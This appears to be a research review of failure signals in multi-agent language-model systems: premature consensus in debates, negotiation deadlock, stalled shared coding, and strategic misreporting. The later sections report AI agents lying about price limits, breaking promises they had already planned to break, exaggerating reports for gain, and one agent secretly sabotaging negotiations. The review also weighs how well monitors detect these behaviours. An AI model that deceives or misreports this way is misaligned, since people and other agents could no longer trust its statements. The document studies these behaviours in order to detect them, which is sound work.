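*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Pitre, Hou and colleagues, measures how often premature consensus occurs. It draws on 7,300 runs on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Most groups had three, five or seven agents, and the models were open ones ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round. A language model labelled what had gone wrong in each of these, often finding several faults in the same debate, and identified premature consensus in 59.6% of them.

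For comparison, the researchers labelled 500 successful debates from the six datasets that did not involve programming. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of these, compared with 71% of the failed debates from the same datasets. (The 71% is higher than the 59.6% because it leaves out programming and weights the datasets to match the successful sample.) Agents stuck to a wrong framing after a correction in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Because 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind, an alarm that sounded at any error would be almost useless.

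The gap between 71% and 20% probably overstates how well premature consensus distinguishes failed debates from successful ones. The instructions for labelling failed debates implied that something had gone wrong, while those for successful debates did not reveal the outcome. A labeller that knows a group got the answer wrong has more reason to call its agreement premature.

A second set of 304 debates allows a fairer comparison. It consists of 152 pairs, each with one right and one wrong debate on the same question. The labeller, which did not know which debates were right, found premature consensus in 134 of the 304, split almost evenly between right and wrong. Hiding the outcome may not explain the whole difference from the first set, since pairing also controls for the question's difficulty and most of the paired debates ran three rounds or more. Still, premature consensus alone was a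 very weak predictor of which debate in a pair would fail.

### Predicting it one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues used the same 304 debates to test whether a program could predict three errors one round before they began. The errors were premature consensus, failed recovery after disagreement, and failure to recover after an agent answered "unknown". They defined the second as agents noticing a dispute but never settling it on its merits.

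Their predictor was a random forest that combined the outputs of 300 decision trees. After each round it received 40 measurements, such as the size of the majority, how many agents had just changed their answers, how many had switched back to an earlier answer, and how confident the agents said they were. Its inputs did not include the text of the messages or the name of the dataset the question came from. For each test, the researchers held out both debates on one question and trained the forest on the other 151 pairs, so that it could not learn about a question from one debate and use that on the other. These tests do not show how well the forest would do on a new kind of task, because every dataset was represented in training.

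The table gives the AUROC of the forest and three alternatives. The first was a simple statistical model that used only the round number, whether the agents were split and how many different answers they had given. The second was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, that read the debate so far. The third was a rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed.

| Error | Random forest | Round and split | Language-model judge | Any disagreement |
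|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Failed recovery after "unknown" | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The forest did best on all three errors, but for the first two, most of its advantage over guessing came from information that the simple model also had. The language-model judge was at a disadvantage because it could answer only yes or no and so could not rank the debates finely.

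The score of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks because the third error can, by definition, only follow an "unknown" answer, which is also the main warning sign. A rule that warned whenever an agent abstained had 74% precision and 92% recall. The forest had higher precision (88%) but lower recall (74%), so it wasn't clearly better. Its recall on the other two errors was 69% and 70%. The paper's introduction claims very high recall and lists a partly different set of errors, but in the results only the simple rules reached such recall, mostly by warning on nearly every debate.

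The labeller decided when premature consensus began by reading the agents' answers in each round, and the forest predicted that decision from the same answers. Some of the forest's success may therefore reflect how the labeller defines premature consensus. The labels are also noisy, since two labelling runs agreed in only 81.2% of debates on whether premature consensus had occurred.

More importantly, the forest predicts premature consensus, not whether the final answer is right. Premature consensus was about as common in right debates as in wrong ones, so even a perfect forecast of it would barely help an operator guess which answers will be wrong. The 304 debates were also split equally between right and wrong by design, and debates in real use would not be.

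### Which agreements to distrust

Tang and colleagues found more disagreement in debates that failed, which seems to conflict with the idea that agreement is a warning. Part of the explanation is that their small models apparently often never reached agreement on the fairly simple questions they were given. Stronger groups may fail without showing disagreement. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer exam questions with up to ten options, then discuss them for three rounds. The agents ended up unanimous on 4,020 of 4,158 questions, and 586 of those unanimous answers were wrong, so disagreement in the final votes could not have flagged them.

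Disagreement at the start was a better warning sign. The agents' first answers differed on 1,963 questions, and 23.9% of these ended in a unanimous wrong answer, compared with 5.3% of the 2,195 questions on which the agents agreed from the start. A failed debate can therefore begin with high disagreement and end with none. Tang and colleagues' measure of conflict between agents averages over all rounds, so it would reflect the early dispute even if the group later became unanimous.

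The debates that Pitre and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. When the agents agreed in the first round, before seeing one another's answers, they were right 82.1% of the time. Longer debates ended in a right answer only 46.4% of the time. First-round agreement is the most trustworthy, partly because it occurs on easy questions and partly because the agents reached it separately. Agreement deserves more suspicion when agents who initially disagreed agree as soon as they see one another's votes, particularly if nobody has added any evidence.

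The figures in *From Debate to Decision* give a rough idea of how well this pattern would work as an alarm. Flagging every unanimous answer that followed an initial split would have caught 80% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also flagged around 40% of the correct ones. About one in four flagged answers would have been wrong, compared with about one in seven if unanimous answers were flagged at random, so a reviewer would still mostly be checking correct answers.

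Adding the agents' stated probabilities helps somewhat in detecting wrong unanimous answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues asked each agent to assign a probability to every option, and averaged these across the group. They kept every option whose average exceeded a threshold, set on other questions so that the kept options would include the right answer about 95% of the time. If more than one option remained, the question went to a person. After the last round, this flagged 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the right ones. A simpler rule, which sent a question to a person whenever the top option averaged below 95%, did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones.

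The results behind these averages differ widely between subjects. In law, the first method flagged 97.5% of wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9% of right ones, so its flags gave the reviewer almost no useful information. In maths, it rarely flagged a right answer but caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones. In debates run by Pitre and colleagues, agents' confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points when the final answer was wrong and only 5.5 points when it was right. Final confidence was still slightly higher for right answers, at 93 out of 100 compared with 89 for wrong ones. A single confidence figure is therefore not very informative. A probability for every option may be more useful because it shows whether an agent still considers an alternative plausible.

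The most promising combination of warning signs is an initial split, a sudden move to unanimity and stated probabilities that remain spread out. None of these studies tested all three together as an advance warning. *From Debate to Decision* has probabilities from after every round, but it uses only those from the last round to compare wrong and right unanimous answers.

Up to 117 of the 586 wrong answers in *From Debate to Decision* were unanimous from the start, so early disagreement could not have flagged them. Catching such errors requires evidence from outside the group. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents for questions that combine several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, and premature consensus became less common. Using seven agents instead of three did not significantly reduce failures.

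## Negotiation time and stalled work

Agreement can also come too late. When agents bargain over a price, a budget or a shared resource, a long negotiation may mean they will never settle, but it may also mean they are learning about each other or working towards a better deal.

### Why negotiations take time

The standard starting point is Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Waiting is costly. In one version, each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's share by a discount factor, δ_A for player A and δ_B for player B, so a factor of 0.9 means a loss of 10% per round. Suppose A keeps x whenever A proposes, and B keeps y whenever B proposes. Each proposer offers the other player exactly what that player could get by waiting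 a round:

In Rubinstein's alternating-offers bargaining model, agents A and B take turns proposing how to split a surplus of size 1. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ_A for A and δ_B for B, where both factors are between 0 and 1. Let x be the share A keeps when A proposes, and y the share B keeps when B proposes. Each proposer offers the other agent just enough to make accepting as good as waiting a round to make a counteroffer, so 1 − x = δ_B · y and 1 − y = δ_A · x. Solving these equations gives x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A · δ_B).

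If both discount factors are 0.9 and A goes first, A keeps 0.53 and B accepts 0.47. If B is less patient, with a factor of 0.4, A keeps 0.94. B accepts immediately in both cases, because the players know everything relevant and B can't gain by holding out.

Delay serves a purpose when it reveals one side's private information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a seller that doesn't know whether a buyer expects high or low sales. In theory, if the seller makes the first offer, a buyer that expects high sales accepts it, while one that expects low sales makes a counteroffer in round 2. The seller can therefore infer from the delay that the buyer expects low sales. In other settings, delay might reveal that a party has a good alternative and can wait.

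Delay can also mean that no deal is possible, because the most a buyer will pay is less than the least a seller will take. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), no deal was possible in a third of the 1,800 negotiations that each model faced. Twelve of the 13 models correctly avoided a deal in all of these cases. After each round, the models also estimated the other side's urgency, attitude and price limit. The leading models' estimates were no more accurate after ten rounds than at the start, so language models may learn less from extra rounds than the theory suggests.

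Rubinstein's model is also a limited guide to agents that work together. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out that the model leaves out any relationship the parties have beyond the bargain, but agents that share a codebase keep affecting one another while they disagree.

### Ways to measure delay

The simplest measure of negotiation time is the number of rounds, but experiments define a round differently. Liang and Xu count each offer and the response to it as a round. Others count one claim from every agent, or one proposal followed by a vote. Thresholds in rounds therefore don't carry over from one set-up to another.

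An observer can also count messages or tokens, although the token count may include private reasoning as well as what the agents say to each other. Token use can rise while the number of rounds falls. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 settled in fewer rounds when it used more computation for reasoning.

How long a negotiation takes in clock time depends partly on how busy the system is. *LLM-X* (2026) tested a message exchange for negotiating agents and reports that messages took longer to arrive as more agents negotiated at once.

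Another option is to measure concessions, or how far each agent's offer moves towards the other's. Small concessions can be a sign of deadlock, but an agent may also be saving larger ones for the deadline. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces this idea to 1998 work by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, whose formulas calculate an agent's next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. An operator could set such an agent to hold firm until the last few rounds.

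### Slow negotiations with good results

Liang and Xu's main experiment covered 2,160 negotiations between pairs of agents running on the same model. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer and seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40. Both agents knew everything else, including the production cost, the retail price and each other's discount factors.

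The benchmark was a mathematical solution for perfectly rational agents, which settle within two rounds and average 1.25. The language models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average. The table groups the models into three tiers of capability. "Value captured" is the share of the best possible joint profit that the agents obtained, before any deduction for delay.

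| Agents | Agreement | Average rounds | Value captured | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | none |

The strongest models took the longest and made the best deals. Across all models, the agents captured 95.4% of the possible value before counting delay and 66.2% after. The lower figure depends on the discount factors in the agents' instructions, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Liang and Xu treat that figure as a stress test, since a real exchange between language models takes seconds and may cost a firm very little.

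Some of the extra rounds came from trial and error. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, about midway between the two demand levels, rather than an offer designed to reveal which kind of buyer they faced. Other extra rounds came from hard bargaining. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did with the roles reversed, and it earned $931 rather than $680.

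The number of negotiation rounds is a poor warning sign. GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.40 rounds and captured 84.6% of the value, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.31 and captured 99.8%. The count was also a weak guide to the buyer's private information, since buyers with low demand took only 0.2 rounds longer than those with high demand. The agents' instructions affected the count more. Pairs averaged 3.39 rounds when both sides were told to be patient and 2.63 when the buyer was told to be very impatient, so an operator would need a separate threshold for each configuration.

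Failures were also too rare for a simple alarm to work well. Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations ended without a deal. An alarm that sounded in 5% of all negotiations, or 108, would have been wrong at least 84 times.

A short negotiation can be a worse sign than a long one. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) used a language model to label what happened in 720 negotiation games. Agents avoided negotiating or narrowed the negotiation too soon more often in rounds where they failed to improve on a poor result than in other rounds with poor results. This correlation doesn't establish that more talk would have helped.

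### Negotiating with a saboteur

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied delay caused by an agent that secretly wanted negotiations to fail. This agent and four honest ones negotiated over a project with five issues and four options for each. In every round, one agent proposed a complete deal and the others voted. A deal needed the support of four of the five agents, and the game ended without a deal if none had passed after 15 rounds. The honest agents could always have outvoted the fifth, because every game had at least seven possible deals that met all their minimum requirements.

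The same agents played 20 games in a row. In some versions, they scored one another's trustworthiness after each game and saw their own scores in the next. Some also received advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The table gives results for Grok 4.1 Fast when agents chose their own criteria for trust. The honest agents included either one or two hard bargainers, which held out for more than their minimum.

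| | Agreement, two hard bargainers | Rounds to agree | Agreement, one hard bargainer | Rounds to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 12.42 | 45.5% | 10.72 |
| Scores only | 46.5% | 12.91 | 45.0% | 10.71 |
| Scores and advice | 53.5% | 10.61 | 68.5% | 8.89 |

Agents that knew whom to distrust reached agreement faster only when they also had advice on using that knowledge. The effect depended on the model. In the version with advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did, but its average negotiation shortened only from 12.73 rounds to 12.59 with two hard bargainers, and from 11.45 to 10.31 with one.

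These averages leave out failed games, so they understate how long the agents negotiated. If each failed game counts as 15 rounds, Grok's average with one hard bargainer falls from about 13.1 rounds to about 10.8.

The votes show how close a group is to agreement, which the number of rounds doesn't. In many failed games, a proposal that met every honest agent's minimum fell one vote short because a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it. With two hard bargainers and trust scores, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. One agent rejected an offer in round 8 partly because so many rounds remained. A group that is repeatedly one vote short might need only a reminder that a single vote is decisive, while a group that is three votes short needs a different proposal.

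Every game had a saboteur, so the experiment can't show whether negotiations take longer with one than without one. Treating delay as a sign of sabotage would require that comparison.

### Deadlock while both sides move

Zhou, Chen and Li describe a clearer sign of deadlock in two 2026 papers, *Sharing the Road* and *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*. Both papers report 1,080 negotiations with the same design, random seed and agreement rates, so they count here as one experiment.

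Two agents running on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, bargained over road space. One represented autonomous vehicles and the other human-driven ones. In each round, both agents claimed a share of the road. If the claims added up to 1 or less, each agent received the share it claimed and the negotiation ended. If they still added up to more than 1 after five rounds, a fixed rule divided the road according to traffic.

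The table follows three of the negotiations. It gives the individual claims for the deadlock and only the totals for the other two.

| Round | Autonomous vehicles' claim | Human drivers' claim | Total in the deadlock | Total in a successful negotiation | Total as demands rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
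| 4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 | settled | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.15 | settled | 1.42 |

In the deadlock, the agent for autonomous vehicles gave up 0.05 in every round after the first, but the agent for human drivers raised its claim by the same amount each time, so they got no closer to a deal. The human drivers' agent dismissed one of these concessions in its private notes as a stalling tactic.

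The useful quantity is the gap between what the agents want and what is available:

G(t) = a(t) + h(t) − 1,

where a(t) and h(t) are the two claims in round t. The gap stays at 0.15 in the deadlock, while in the successful negotiation it shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 to zero. Watching one agent's concessions would have been misleading. The agent for autonomous vehicles conceded 0.20 over the course of the deadlock, four times as much as it conceded in the successful negotiation.

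The initial gap was misleading too. The negotiation in the last column began with the smallest gap of the three and ended with the largest. In all three, the change from round 1 to round 2 pointed towards the eventual outcome, and would have given three rounds of warning for the two failures. But Zhou and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and did not test the trend across all 1,080 negotiations. The gap also depends on public claims, which may differ from what an agent privately wants.

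Zhou and colleagues did test a related pattern, in which one agent criticises or pressures the other, which then raises its demand. This happened at least once in all 330 negotiations that failed and in only 20 of the 750 that succeeded. Negotiation length may explain part of this difference, because an agent can't raise its demand before round 2. Negotiations that settled in the first round had no chance to show the pattern, while failed ones had four more rounds in which to show it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't adjust for length. A fairer test would compare only negotiations still open at the same round.

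Agents' tone was a weaker indicator of whether a negotiation would succeed than changes in their demands. Agents answered pressure with more pressure about as often in successful negotiations (43%) as in failed ones (42%). But they lowered their demands after pressure 52% of the time in successful negotiations and only 24% of the time in failed ones.

Neither paper tests time as a predictor, but their averages suggest that longer negotiations were more likely to fail. In the version where the agents had background knowledge about traffic and both were instructed to bargain aggressively, 43 of 135 negotiations succeeded and the average length was 3.77 rounds. The 92 failures took five rounds each, so the 43 successes took about 49 rounds in total, and at most six of them needed a second round. At least 94% of the negotiations still open after round 1 therefore failed.

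When both agents had instructions to be fair, 134 of 135 negotiations succeeded, in an average of 1.10 rounds. The same arithmetic shows that at least three successes took more than one round, so at most a quarter of the negotiations still open after the first round failed. An unsettled first round was thus a strong warning of failure for aggressive agents but a weak one for fair-minded agents. An operator who knows the agents' instructions could take this into account, but an outside observer might not be able to.

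As in the supply-chain experiment, quick agreement did not always mean a good deal. Fair-minded agents left more of the road unused. About 73% of their agreements allocated more than 80% of the road, compared with 98% of agreements between aggressive agents.

### Stalled work on shared code

Agents that build software together may never exchange formal offers, but an observer can still compare the work they propose with the work that gets accepted. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents used pull requests to propose changes to the main version of a shared codebase. Anthropic varied the group size from 10 to 80 agents and measured the share of pull requests merged by the end of the 12 hours.

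That share fell as the groups grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Judged only by the number of new pull requests, these groups would have looked productive.

A growing backlog of pull requests could plausibly be an early sign of worse trouble, because the longer a change waits, the more the code around it changes and the more likely a conflict becomes. Anthropic tracked pull requests over the 12 hours but did not test whether an early backlog predicted how a run would end.

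Newer models merged most of what they opened, but not all of them did so by working together better. Anthropic measured code sharing as the proportion of a file that other agents wrote. It then averaged this across each agent's files, weighting each file by the proportion the agent wrote. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another has sharing scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so its weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. A score of zero means that the agent shared no files.

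Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview kept their merge rates high by hardly sharing files. This avoids conflicts, but it makes a high merge rate weak evidence that the agents can coordinate when their work overlaps. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fairly high level of sharing. Operators should therefore read the two measures together. A low merge rate with high sharing suggests that agents are interfering with one another's work. A high merge rate with almost no sharing suggests that they have divided up the work and may not have tested whether the parts fit together.

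Neither measure reflects the quality of the result. All the groups produced bad games, which did not run at a playable speed and had confusing interfaces.

The overloaded job queue described earlier is a more extreme case of activity without progress. In one run, the system accepted only about one request in 20,500. Counting requests would have shown a sharp rise in activity but not that almost all of it was wasted. The share of requests accepted each minute would be a better indicator. It might have fallen well before the end of the run, but Anthropic reports only the totals.

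### Has anyone tested delay as a predictor?

None of these studies tests whether rising negotiation time predicts later conflict between AI agents. Liang and Xu treat negotiation rounds as overhead, and Sarker and colleagues treat them as an outcome. In the traffic experiment, a fixed rule took over after five rounds, so the agents could not block or undo each other's work after talks failed. Testing delay as a warning of conflict would require agents that keep working side by side after a negotiation stalls.

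In the closest test, which involved people, *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019) used machine learning to predict which pairs would still disagree at the deadline. Features of the bargaining recorded early in the game predicted disagreement as accurately as the amount of money at stake did, and combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. This is evidence that the early course of a negotiation can warn of a missed deal, at least among people. It does not show that a longer negotiation makes hostile behaviour more likely afterwards.

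## Strategic misreporting between agents

Votes, claims and offers are useful signals only if agents are honest. A seller may overstate its costs, or a member of a team may promise to do its share and then leave the work to the others. An observer who believes such statements can misjudge how close a group is to disagreement or instability.

### Misreports, errors and silence

An agent misreports when it misstates its own preferences, information or intentions, so an observer can only tell a misreport from an error by knowing what information the agent had at the time. A warehouse agent that reports 60 boxes when its records show 40 has misreported, but if its records wrongly show 60, the same report is an error. An agent that doesn't mention the boxes at all may mislead others just as badly, but it leaves no statement to check.

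Promises need extra care because an agent can make one truthfully and later break it. For example, an agent might say it will volunteer for a job, then change its mind when it hears that two others have volunteered too.

A misreport is strategic when the agent stands to gain from it. How often agents misreport strategically depends on the rules they work under, what they know about one another, and what they lose by breaking a commitment.

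### Rules that reward false preferences

Suppose three students apply to three schools with one place each. Ana and Ben both rank the schools X, Y, Z, while Cal ranks them Y, X, Z. School X ranks Ben first, Ana second and Cal third. School Y ranks Ana first, Cal second and Ben third.

Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used for its public schools, each school first considers the students who listed it as their top choice, and its acceptances are final. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, school X takes Ben, school Y takes Cal, and Ana ends up at school Z, her last choice. If Ana falsely lists Y as her top choice, Y takes her instead of Cal.

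A different rule, deferred acceptance, removes this temptation. Schools hold applicants provisionally and can drop them when a better one applies. An honest Ana loses X to Ben, applies to Y and displaces Cal. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the students, which means that no false list can ever get a student a better place than an honest one. Write t for student i's true ranking, s for any other list the student could submit, r for the lists of the other students, and φᵢ for the place student i receives. Then

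φᵢ(t, r) ≿ᵢ φᵢ(s, r), for every s and every r,

where ≿ᵢ means "at least as good for student i".

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five mechanisms in markets with five applicants and five places. The applicants ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. On two sets of preferences from an earlier experiment with people, 95% of agents reported their preferences honestly under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% of people. Under a variant that is more efficient but not strategy-proof, 87% of agents and about 70% of people were honest. Agents misreported far more often under the Boston mechanism, and many of those that misreported got a better place by doing so.

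Incentives don't explain every false list. Top trading cycles, a mechanism in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, is also strategy-proof, yet only about 70% to 90% of Gemini's lists were truthful under it. The false lists can't have gained the agents anything, so they look more like misunderstandings of the rule than successful manipulation. Agents also misreported more in job markets than in school or nursery markets, although the underlying problem was the same. A monitor that counts false lists would therefore need a different threshold for each mechanism, and perhaps for each model and setting.

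### Private information in bargaining

Suppose a seller would accept $1.00 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2.00. If both know these limits, $1.50 is the natural price. If the buyer doesn't know the seller's limit, the seller can claim it can't go below $1.80 and hope to settle near $1.90.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with groceries and household basics. Pairs of agents running on the same model had up to six rounds to agree on a price. In each round, both sent a message and a price, and they had a deal once the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask. The researchers varied who knew whose price limit and ran 320 negotiations for each of five models.

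GPT-5.2, which could see both sides' price limits, rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). Withholding information scored 2, and misleading but technically true statements scored 1. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. These agents mostly misled without saying anything false. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Some made false claims, such as a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that gave a minimum about $1 above its real one.

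With all five models, the less-informed side got most of the gains from the trade, although theory predicts that the better-informed side should. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyers that didn't know the seller's limit got 70% of the gains, and sellers that didn't know the buyer's limit got 68%. The uninformed agents tended to open with ambitious prices, and the informed ones conceded towards those prices. This doesn't prove that the misleading statements were useless, because no version of the experiment forced the informed agents to be honest.

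When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, its honesty score fell by 0.35 when it acted as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. In one example, the messages were nearly identical before and after training and only the prices had changed, so a detector of unusual messages would have had little to find.

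### Promises that cost nothing to break

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify or enforce. The diner's dilemma shows why an agent might promise one thing and do another. Five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap meal costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person who eats it, while an expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. If all five order the cheap meal, each gains $3. If one of them switches to the expensive meal, the bill rises to $16, or $3.20 each. The diner who switched gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each. Everyone therefore has a reason to promise to order the cheap meal and then order the expensive one, but if all five do this, each gains only $2.

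*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this and five similar games. The models went back on their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The table sorts these broken promises by their effect, assuming that everyone else kept their word. Each rate is the share of scenarios in which the model broke its promise in that way, out of those where it could have.

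| Effect of breaking the promise | Rate |
|---|---|
| Helps the agent without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the agent and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the agent | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

Broken promises are a crude measure of bad faith. Models that could benefit from breaking a promise were about twice as likely to do so when it harmed nobody as when it came at the group's expense. Some broken promises that helped nobody look like mistakes, such as miscalculating how many fish the group could catch before a lake's stock collapsed.

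The researchers told each model what it had announced, rather than letting it make its own promises, and queried one model at a time with every possible combination of announcements. This made the comparison between models fair, but the 56.6% is not an estimate of how often agents break promises they made themselves.

### Comparing reports with later outcomes

The most direct way to catch misreports is to compare them with what turns out to be true. For example, a contractor agent may have a reason to overstate how long each job will take, but the scheduling agent it reports to later learns how long the work took.

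| Job | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minutes (x) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Reported minutes (r) | 16 | 24 | 35 | 44 | 56 |

If the contractor adds a fixed bias b to the truth, then r = x + b, apart from small random errors. To recover b, the scheduler fits the line r = α + βx by least squares. The averages are 30 for x and 35 for r, so

β = Σ(x − 30)(r − 35) / Σ(x − 30)² = 1000/1000 = 1,

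α = 35 − 1 × 30 = 5.

A slope of 1 and an intercept of 5 mean that the contractor adds about five minutes to every job, long or short, so the scheduler can subtract five minutes from the next estimate. If the contractor instead exaggerated in proportion to the length of the job, the slope would be above 1.

The regression can't show why the reports are too high, because a contractor that honestly underestimates its own speed would produce the same numbers. One way to distinguish this error from strategic misreporting is to check whether the bias changes with the incentive.

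*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) varied an adviser model's incentive to misreport. The adviser was given a number ω between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver, which would then choose an action a. The receiver's payoff was −(a − ω)², so its best action was ω. The adviser's payoff was −(a − ω − b)², which was highest if the receiver chose ω + b. The study tested eight models with five values of b, from 0 to 0.12, and collected nearly 40,000 messages.

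When b was zero, every model reported the true value, ω, exactly. When b was positive, the models generally reported ω + b, and regressing their reports on ω gave a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about b. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. The offset is hard to explain as an error because it appears only when the adviser has a reason to misreport, and its size matches b. Instructions to be honest or to maximise the payoff made almost no difference.

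A receiver that has seen enough past cases can easily correct this kind of exaggeration by subtracting b. In the standard theory of cheap talk, a biased adviser is vague instead, naming only the range that ω falls in. When b is 0.12, the most informative outcome in the theory has just two ranges, 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1. Such vague messages can be true, so a search for false statements would not detect them.

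The models did not choose vagueness on their own, but some could be vague when instructed. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the four other models almost never did. Vagueness would not have helped the models against a receiver that learns to correct for bias, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do when vagueness does help.

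The researchers also found a serious error in their own detector by checking the text of the messages directly. The detector had parsed the message "Interval 7" as the number 7, and so classified GPT-5.5 as using two ranges when it was correctly using seven. Checking the text is a sensible precaution for any monitor that converts messages into numbers.

Waiting for outcomes to check agents' reports has two drawbacks for early warning. It can't catch an agent whose first lie comes when it matters most. The report may also influence the outcome. A contractor that estimates 35 minutes for a 30-minute job may take all 35, which makes the estimate look honest.

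### Comparing overlapping reports

If several agents report on the same thing, an observer can check their reports against each other before the outcome is known. When two reports contradict each other, at least one is false, and a third can suggest which.

Anthropic tested whether agents make use of this. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

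As one scout lied more often, routing accuracy fell to 62% for listeners running on Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Anthropic compared the models with a simple strategy that trusted every scout and averaged their reports, and another that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models recovered more of the decision quality lost by trusting every scout rather than knowing the truth. These scores measure decision quality, not whether the listener could identify the liar, so they don't give a precision or recall for detecting lies.

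This method works faster when the reports overlap more. Suppose the liar lies in 30% of its reports, and two honest scouts cover the same fact as the liar half the time. About 15% of the liar's reports then expose it, so the first exposure comes after about seven reports on average. In an episode of 10 to 15 decisions, much of the damage might already be done by then. A liar that knew which facts the others could see could avoid exposure by lying only about the rest.

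The method also assumes that the honest reports are independent. If two scouts share a faulty source or coordinate their lies, comparison with the majority will flag the wrong agent. Overlapping reports also don't help with facts that only one agent holds, which were decisive in Anthropic's hidden-information experiment. A listener that distrusts every unconfirmed claim would discard those facts.

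### Comparing private plans with public claims

An operator who can read an agent's private notes may be able to spot a misreport before anyone acts on it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own promises in the same six games, this time over ten rounds. In each round, five agents each wrote a private plan, announced an action in turn, and then chose what to do. Afterwards, they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6.

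The researchers call a broken promise premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement:

premeditation rate = (broken promises where plan and announcement differed) / (all broken promises).

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an agent announces something other than what it plans to do. In the games where agents broke the most promises, it would have caught over 90% of the broken promises, and it would have sounded before any agent made its final choice. But when GPT-5.2 played the volunteer's dilemma, in which one agent must bear a cost or all of them suffer, the alarm would have caught only 4.5%, because the model mostly broke its promises by changing its mind after the announcements.

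High recall is also less informative when nearly every promise is broken. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the diner's dilemma, so a detector that flagged every promise would have been right 96.7% of the time. The premeditation rate doesn't measure precision, because it leaves out agents that planned to break a promise and then kept it.

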